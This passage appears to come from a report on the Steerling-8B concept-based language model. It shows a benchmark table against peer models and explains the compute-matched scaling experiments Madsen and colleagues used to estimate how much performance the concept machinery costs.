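| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers on average. The instruction-trained model is about 26% behind the five models in the table by the same kind of comparison. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap to the best models of late 2026 is far larger.

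The concepts may not explain all of this gap, because the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. To compare at equal compute, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without concepts. They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale up. The concept machinery's share of the parameters shrinks, from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter core to 4% in Steerling.

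The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In the fitted curves, models with concepts improve faster with compute than ordinary models, and would eventually overtake them if the trend continued. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed list of concepts holding back the smallest models, not to a real advantage. Steerling also used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept models in these tests. Training an ordinary model with the same data, design and compute as Steerling would directly measure any loss of accuracy at that size.
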